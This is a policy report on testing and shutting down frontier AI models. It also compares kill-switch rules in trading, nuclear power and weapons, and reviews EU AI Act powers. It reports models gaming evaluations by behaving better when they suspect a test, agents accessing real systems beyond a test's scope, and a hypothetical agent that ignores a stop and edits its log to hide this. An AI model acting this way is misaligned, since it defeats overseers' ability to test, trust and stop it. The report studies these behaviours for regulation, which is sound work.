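The large drop concerns only one part of controllability. The sandbox test measures whether a model respects limits, and a model that does well on it could still ignore an instruction to stop. Anthropic doesn't seem to have treated the result as decisive. It rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. It had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

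### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

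A test result can still be valid if the model suspects it is being tested, provided it behaves as it would otherwise. There is some early evidence that this model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried a simple experiment in a honeypot, a test environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

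In another of peralice's results, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark of honeypots, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But outside the recognisable honeypots, Fable seemed to exploit weak grading about as often as Opus did. A regulator who used only the honeypots would have concluded that Fable, the newer model, cheated about a third as often.

A model could therefore pass a test and still cheat often in ordinary work. For illustration, we can assume that the experiment's cheating rates, 7% when the model suspects a test and 34% when it doesn't, hold everywhere. If the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it will cheat in about 8% of them and pass a test that allows 10%. If it suspects a test in only a tenth of its ordinary work, it will cheat there about 31% of the time.

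Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. An investigator reviews each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal workings, and an AI judge then scores it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic's published safety report for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, and this criticism seems fair. A regulator could require developers to run the same scenarios with and without a cue that suggests a test, and to report the difference along with the failure rate.

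Convincing a model that it isn't being tested may be very hard. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an open-source agent running in a sandbox on the institute's own research platform had identified the institute by name despite countermeasures, and had also inferred who one of the human operators was.

If a model suspects it is being tested, that weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. In a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given it internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

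Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the episode can't easily be dismissed on the grounds that the model thought everything was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

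### How many trials are enough

A regulator might require that a model ignore fewer than one stop instruction in a thousand. If a developer runs 3,000 independent trials and the model stops every time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. This is because a model with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^3000 chance of showing no failures, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

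The clean record is therefore compatible with a failure rate just below the limit. At that rate, a model given a million stop instructions a day would ignore nearly 1,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. But a few failures can be enough to reject a model. Nine in 43 runs put the underlying rate between about 11% and 35%, which is too high for almost any standard.

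The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which a developer could easily violate. It might reach 3,000 trials by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the scenario almost entirely determines whether the model stops, the developer effectively has only 30 observations, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

Suspicion also reduces the number of useful trials. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 3,000 trials, only 120 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If it never fails in those 120, the upper bound on its failure rate when unsuspecting is about 2.5%. Even that bound may be too low, because the scenarios that arouse no suspicion could be unusually simple.

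Developers who can repeat a test may eventually pass it by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If the developer can take the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. A rule that sets a pass mark therefore also needs to require developers to report every attempt.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, and an overall rate can be misleading. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed its models could have had internet access during a cyber evaluation. It found three cases of unauthorised access to real outside systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, then widened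 the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

The rate is one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the last. Neither figure is much use for predicting the next incident, because all four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by a single outside partner, where a configuration error gave the model internet access despite instructions to the model that it had none. The rate under those conditions was presumably much higher than either figure, and a developer who tested only correctly configured environments would never have seen it.

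A limit on a model's failure rate means little without a description of the test scenarios. Mythos 5.2 failed 3.1% of the time in the weakened sandbox, far above a 0.1% limit, but Anthropic designed those scenarios to be tempting. A developer who had to meet the limit could make the scenarios less tempting more easily than it could make the model safer, which is a good reason for someone else to choose them.

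### Who runs the test and what they can see

An outside evaluator's conclusions depend on how much of the system the developer lets them access. The table lists four levels of access, each adding to the one above.

| The evaluator can see | What it can check | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and actions | How often the model breaks a limit or ignores a stop | Whether the model suspected a test |
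| Written reasoning | How often the model puts a suspicion into words | Unwritten suspicions, and reasoning that doesn't match the model's behaviour |
| Readouts of internal workings | Whether a suspicion seems to have affected a choice | Errors in the readouts or in their interpretation |
| Training and incident records | How many attempts came before a pass, and what has gone wrong in use | Anything the developer didn't record or hand over |

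Most of Cheema's questions require the third level. The second level is also becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in UK AISI's pre-release tests, many properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

The people with the deepest access to a model are usually the least independent. Anthropic's own staff, for example, can test a model at every level, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the trade-offs in auditing. Auditors who see technical information can give better assurance, but sharing it raises the risk of a leak. Using the company's own staff, alone or with outsiders, reduces that risk but raises more doubts about independence than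 outsourcing the whole audit. More frequent audits stay relevant for longer but take more of the development teams' time.

A government institute is less dependent on the developer's finances, but it may depend on the developer for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. An institute in this position might reasonably worry that it would lose access to the next model if it published a harsh report. UK AISI has still published critical findings, including the Mythos 5 incident, which embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory powers for model access and independent verification of safety claims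 among the gaps in the country's approach. Statutory audits and the evaluation duties in the EU's code of practice are other ways to make outside checks less dependent on goodwill.

Outside evaluators can also cause the harm they are looking for. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work around the end of September: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a review of how it designs them. A law that required independent evaluation would need to set security standards for the evaluators too, which would probably limit the number of organisations able to do the work.

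If each country ran its own tests, developers could face a different pass mark in every market. A network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, including the United States and Britain but not China, has started to agree on methods. It completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods would make it easier for countries to accept each other's results, although the guidance doesn't require them to.

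UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It sets out the technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent, and says they could later inform formal technical standards. In September, the British Prime Minister had committed to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The paper creates no duties, and the institute says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

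The paper's most important point for a testing rule is that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, as were the models in the Anthropic and UK AISI incidents. A test required only before release would have come too late for all of them. To prevent such incidents, a regulator would need to require some checks before a developer first gives a new model tools and a network connection, even inside the company.

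## Existing shutdown rules for trading systems, reactors and weapons

Rules in several other fields already require people to test a machine before letting it act on the outside world, and to be able to stop it afterwards. Algorithmic trading, nuclear power and autonomous weapons are probably the closest precedents for AI, although their rules vary a lot in strength.

| Field | Who can stop the machine | Who tests the stop | What follows a breach | International reach |
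|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading in the EU | The trading firm; trading venues can also cancel orders | The firm, every year | National regulators can fine the firm | Binding across the EU only |
| Nuclear reactors | Automatic systems and the plant's operators; a national regulator can order a shutdown | The operator, under the regulator's supervision | National penalties, but none under the treaty | Voluntary design standards, and a binding treaty that relies on peer review |
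| Autonomous weapons | The armed forces that use them | The same armed forces | No penalty for lacking an off switch; the laws of war still cover unlawful attacks | A voluntary declaration and a text without legal force |

### Kill functionality in trading

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm in the EU to have "kill functionality", which is the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they are connected to. A firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Its compliance staff need either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with the people who have it.

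Cancelling orders doesn't stop a faulty algorithm from sending new ones, and it can't reverse a completed trade. Other articles of the regulation therefore require a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must have a plan for the orders and positions left behind. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event and must involve someone other than the trader.

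Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, the firm must test it in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and that, where necessary, the firm can switch it off in a stressed market. The algorithm then starts running under preset limits, for example on the number and value of its orders.

Once a year the firm must review all its algorithms and controls. The review includes a test of whether the algorithms, controls and kill function can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The firm's own risk managers write the validation report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check it, and its senior managers approve it. The regulation doesn't require an outside auditor to take part.

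A companion law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires trading venues to have their own kill function, partly for cases in which a member's systems can't delete its orders. A firm that loses control of its software can then ask the venue to delete them.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market over 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US market regulator, the SEC, described the incident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

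The faulty system was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different markets. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had used a counter to stop once an order was filled, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed an update on only seven of the router's eight servers. The update reused a setting that had once activated the old function. When trading opened, the eighth server ran that function and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

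Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the router. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when to disconnect it, so technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the update from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running the old function too.

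A European-style kill function might not have helped Knight much by itself, because so many of the orders had already become trades. The automatic cut-off after repeated executions fits this case better. Even an alert within five seconds would have come after about 7,400 trades. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline would have let Knight's router run for two-thirds of the episode. An AI rule would have to base its deadline on how fast an agent can do damage, and some agents will do it faster than any human can respond.

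The company could presumably have disconnected the router at any time, and one of its trading groups had automatic shutdown for certain strategies. But nobody had decided in advance what should trigger a stop, and the staff understandably wanted to fix the problem first. An AI developer with a working switch could easily make the same mistake.

Knight was also already subject to the SEC's market access rule, which took effect in July 2011. The rule required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, review them regularly and have the chief executive certify them each year. Knight's compliance department concluded that the company met the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in a live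 market. The company fixed that fault but didn't check for other ways its systems might send bad orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. The prospect of losing hundreds of millions of dollars hadn't made the company prepare properly, so a slightly larger fine probably wouldn't have either. This is some evidence against leaving AI companies to test their own switches, even if they have a strong commercial interest in making them work. It is also a reason to doubt the EU's annual validation, which depends on a firm asking itself the right questions.

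Countries can enforce the same rule differently. The EU regulation applies in every member state, but national authorities supervise the firms. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued a briefing in February because those authorities' practices had diverged, including on testing and on the controls that block bad orders.

### Two ways to shut down a reactor

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others. Control rods stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons. A second system may inject boron, which also absorbs neutrons, into the cooling water.

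The International Atomic Energy Agency's design standard *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, which is mainly for water-cooled reactors on land, requires at least two diverse and independent shutdown systems. They must work in different ways, so that one kind of fault is unlikely to disable both, and must not depend on each other or on the same equipment. At least one must be able to keep the reactor shut down by itself, even when the core is at its most reactive.

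An incident at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983 illustrates the value of diversity. An automatic signal should have opened two circuit breakers and cut the power holding up the control rods, but both breakers stuck because the same kind of part failed in each. About half a minute later an operator pressed the manual button, which worked because it also triggered a second mechanism in each breaker.

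Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In a report on backup systems for reactor protection, the IAEA found that design criteria vary among countries and that there is no consensus on how much diversity is enough to prevent such failures. Quick agreement on the equivalent for AI seems unlikely when countries still differ on reactors, which obey the same physics everywhere and which engineers have studied for decades.

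Johnson and Duchac (2017), in *The Development of the New Idea Safety Guide for Design*, also note that IAEA safety standards don't bind the agency's member states. Several countries have nevertheless adopted this standard as national regulation, and a plant there can lose its licence if it doesn't comply.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, binds the countries that join it. Each must license its plants and keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The convention has general provisions on safe design but no technical standard for shutdown. About every three years, each country writes a report on its nuclear safety. The other members read it, send questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting. A country that submits a poor report faces criticism from its peers but no penalty.

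The convention doesn't provide for inspectors to test shutdown systems. The nuclear inspections that supporters of an AI treaty often cite come under separate agreements and check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. They are a better model for detecting a hidden programme than for testing a kill switch.

Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety has been hard to strengthen. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require designs that would prevent accidents and limit large releases of radiation. The members couldn't agree, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

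A peer-review treaty for AI might still be worth having, mostly because governments would give up so little by joining. They would also need information of their own to report. A nuclear regulator can enter a plant and inspect its shutdown systems, but a government that relies on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models might have little to add to what the companies themselves report.

### Deactivating autonomous weapons

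In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls for safeguards that let states detect unintended consequences of military AI and respond, for example by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration isn't legally binding, and each state judges its own compliance. Its wording is still better than that of some kill-switch proposals, because it covers detecting problems as well as shutting systems down.

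A binding rule would most naturally come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. One of its protocols already sets a shutdown rule for a much simpler machine, the anti-personnel mine scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The United States, Russia and China have all accepted this protocol.

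Governments have not agreed on a similar rule for autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the convention's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, proposed that states "should" ensure that such weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a means of destroying, deactivating or neutralising themselves. The "and/or" would allow a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually disables itself. This is reasonable for a drone that may lose its radio link, but the draft sets no deadline or maximum failure rate for this. The "should" is also weaker than the draft's prohibition on using weapons that can't comply with the laws of war.

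The experts spent much of their last session, in September 2026, on how much control people need while a weapon is operating. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes part of that session. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Its delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably couldn't intervene meaningfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepted that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, as long as people control its effects. But it said the draft's measures were a minimum that states must not treat as optional.

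Singapore's objection is a good argument against requiring a person to approve each shot, but a weaker one against requiring an off switch. An operator who is too slow to prevent the first launch may still be able to prevent later ones, particularly if the system has begun firing at the wrong aircraft.

Israel wanted to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment", because it thought the older phrase suggested ongoing human control over a weapon while it operates. The experts adopted the change. Turkey then stated that the text doesn't require constant direct human control and creates no new legal standard, according to a transcript published by the United Nations.

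The experts had to remove several provisions to adopt their final report by consensus on September 4. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the report with a draft from June. The experts dropped a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, a clause against substantial changes to its targets or mission without human approval, and a ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. The United States had argued that this ban duplicated another provision. The deleted provisions matter for shutdown because they would reduce the damage a weapon can do before anyone stops it, or if nobody can stop it.

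*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, points out that the report's definition also covers weapons and components "operating together", even if nobody designed them as one system. One sensor might find a target, a separate program might confirm it, and any of several launchers might fire. If the combination changed from one attack to the next, it would be unclear what an operator had to deactivate, because turning off one launcher might only lead the network to use another.

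Governments still had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report didn't reflect all the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate and warned that another round of discussion wouldn't settle anything. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted states to choose their own forms of human control.

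The review conference met in Geneva in November. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the convention's 128 parties failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest. The same countries could block an AI treaty negotiated in this way, and they have at least as much reason to protect their freedom of action in AI as in weapons.

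### How far the comparisons hold for AI

A little over 400 nuclear reactors are in operation, each at a fixed site, with a licence and a regulator that knows where it is. An AI model that runs only at a few known sites is about as easy to locate, though its developer could start another copy elsewhere within hours. Once a model's weights are public, nobody has a list of the machines that would need to be shut down.

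Trading software is a closer match for a hosted AI model than a reactor or weapon is, because its owner can also update it overnight. But trading software has to send its orders through a trading venue, which can refuse them. No single company can block everything an AI agent does on the open internet, because the agent can send an email, rent a server or log in to a hospital's network, each through a different company.

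The EU has a trading rule that AI regulators could borrow almost directly. Some brokers let clients send orders to a market under the broker's trading code. The broker must monitor each client's orders and run its own checks on them, separate from any the client runs. Only the broker may change the limits used in these checks, and it must be able to cut off any client. A developer that sells access to its model is in much the same position as the broker. Under an equivalent rule, it couldn't leave all the monitoring to the businesses that build agents on the model.

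A nuclear reactor needs cooling for a long time after it shuts down. Just after shutdown, it still gives off about 6% of its full heat output from radioactive decay, or some 180 megawatts for a large reactor that normally produces 3,000. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling, and all three cores melted. People who favour the nuclear comparison tend to assume that a reactor has a known safe state and an AI system doesn't, but the need for cooling makes that contrast less sharp.

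Knight had a similar problem when its router stopped, because it was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. A stopped AI system is simpler to deal with in one respect, since a model that isn't running does nothing. But things the agent has already set up may outlast it, such as a program it installed on someone else's server or a password it gave to an accomplice. A shutdown rule for AI should therefore include a duty to find and undo what the agent left behind, much as the trading rule requires a plan for open positions.

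The most serious difference is that a capable AI agent might try to avoid being stopped, which neither a reactor nor a trading router does. Two diverse shutdown systems protect a reactor well because a fault in one is unlikely to coincide with a fault in the other. An agent trying to keep running could look for weaknesses in both, so reactor engineers' calculations of the chance that both fail together by accident wouldn't apply. Independent shutdown methods would still help, as they would in the Brown University example.

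Testing is also harder to transfer to AI. A manufacturer can lay a few thousand mines, wait 120 days and count the ones that still work, and the results can apply to next year's mines if the design stays the same. An AI model, unlike a mine, may behave differently if it detects a test. Developers also replace frontier models every few months, so test results for the old model may be of little use for the new one. At Knight, old code caused trouble after a much smaller software change.

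Scattered mines are still comparable to open-weight models, because armed forces can't easily recover them, just as a developer can't recall published weights. The protocol therefore requires armed forces to build the stop into each mine. A developer could include an expiry date in the software that comes with the model, but anyone with modest technical skill could remove it. The chip licence that the Center for a New American Security proposed would be closer to the mine's timer, because the person who downloads the model would find the chip much harder to alter.

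## The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a binding law on civilian AI in all 27 member countries. It requires a built-in stop button for AI systems with certain sensitive uses, but this requirement won't apply until December 2027. The Act also includes a separate power to take a frontier model off the European market, which has applied since August 2026. The Council of Europe's convention on AI could bind many more countries but isn't in force.

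### A stop button for high-risk systems

Article 14 of the Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

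The stop must leave the system in a safe state, so it is more than an off switch. An AI system guiding a surgical robot, for instance, shouldn't freeze with an instrument inside the patient. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the developer can either build the measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out. The article gives the power to stop the system to that organisation's staff, not to any public authority.

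A frontier model doesn't fall under Article 14 merely because it is powerful. If a recruitment company builds a CV-screening tool on top of one, the company must give its customers a way to stop the tool, but stopping it leaves the model running for everyone else. An agent built to test cyberattacks, like those that broke into Hugging Face, probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of sensitive uses doesn't include hacking.

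Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems with a listed use, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

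National authorities will do much of the enforcing, and many were slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact.

### Duties on the most capable models

The Act covers frontier models under a different category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually enters this category because its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model as belonging to the category.

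That threshold is now quite low. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^25 operations take roughly 7 million chip-hours. OpenAI's site in Abilene, with the equivalent of about a million H100s, could perform them in seven hours. So the rule should cover every frontier model and a growing number of models well behind the frontier.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what the developer of such a model must do:

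- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay";
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus didn't postpone them. None of them mentions a shutdown capability. A regulator could argue that a developer that can't stop its model hasn't mitigated the risk of losing control of it, but that reading would hold only if a court accepted it.

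The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks, including loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must act before going further, if necessary by holding the model back or withdrawing it. The security measures also cover a model copying its own weights out of the company.

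Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to another already shown to be safe enough, or the company has searched early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is fairly generous, since the field has few qualified evaluators.

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list. The duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies, while a company like Meta has to satisfy the Commission another way.

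### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained its powers to enforce these duties. The table shows how far it had publicly used those powers by December 6.

| Power | What it allows | Public use |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers from a developer | Yes, since August 24 |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, with outside experts if needed | None reported |
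| Measures (Article 93) | Ask a developer to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None reported, though a spokesman has raised the possibility |
| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market in an urgent case | None reported |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None reported |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect. More than 30 companies received them, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese news site. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

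In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's interest in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal proceedings could open before the end of the month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

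On paper, the European Commission has unusually strong powers to evaluate models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights, access to its hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would keep the company from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them. UK AISI has no comparable right.

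Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban would probably exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

Staffing may be a more serious limit than the law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the evaluation unit in July, which works out to about one person for each company that received questions in August. Outside experts could help, but Commission staff still have to choose the tests and judge the results.

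Article 93 is the closest thing in the Act to a shutdown power. Under it, the European Commission "may request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer who refuses risks a fine. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding. Binding commitments would be one way to turn OpenAI's 30-minute rule into a legal duty without passing a new law.

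In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before any formal proceedings. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and it finds, on a first look, that the developer has broken the Act. This could be much faster than an ordinary investigation. However, the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, don't mention this power, and a company might argue in court that only the Act could have created it.

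### Models that nobody has released

The Commission's powers may not cover the incidents that prompted its questions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. 虎嗅网 calls this a structural gap. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers are contesting the Act's reach.

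The Commission's best reply is probably Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word would add little if the duties did not cover anything before release. A company could answer that the duties apply only once a model is on the market, and that the developer must then assess risks from how it built the model and from any further training.

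IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes a second exemption, Article 2(8), which excludes research before release from the Act altogether. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned field trials and fits an agent escaping from a sandbox poorly. The Commission's guidelines can't settle the question, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

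The companies' reading of the definition seems stronger, but its result would be perverse. A developer would have fewer duties for a model whose behaviour it was still discovering than for one it had finished testing, and it might have no duty to tell the EU about an escape. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

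### A model from Singapore that ignores a stop

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it in the EU. A freight company in Rotterdam uses the model as an agent to book shipments. When staff tell the agent to stop, it keeps booking and then edits its log to hide this.

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the European Commission confirms in its guidance. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in Europe, a duty listed in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), so the Commission has someone to contact.

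The AI Office may not learn quickly that an agent has hidden its refusal to stop. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm done, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A few dozen unwanted shipments might not qualify, even though the agent's concealment is much more worrying than the shipping costs. The kill-switch bill in the US House of Representatives handles this better, since it would make sabotage of a shutdown instruction reportable in itself. In the EU, the office could instead learn of the problem through its complaint tool, which is open to anyone, or from a whistleblower at the developer.

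The AI Office could then ask for the developer's test results and incident records. If these weren't enough, Article 92 of the AI Act would let it evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. Experts could repeat the freight task many times to measure how often the model failed to stop when instructed, and examine its internal state for signs that it was treating the task as a test.

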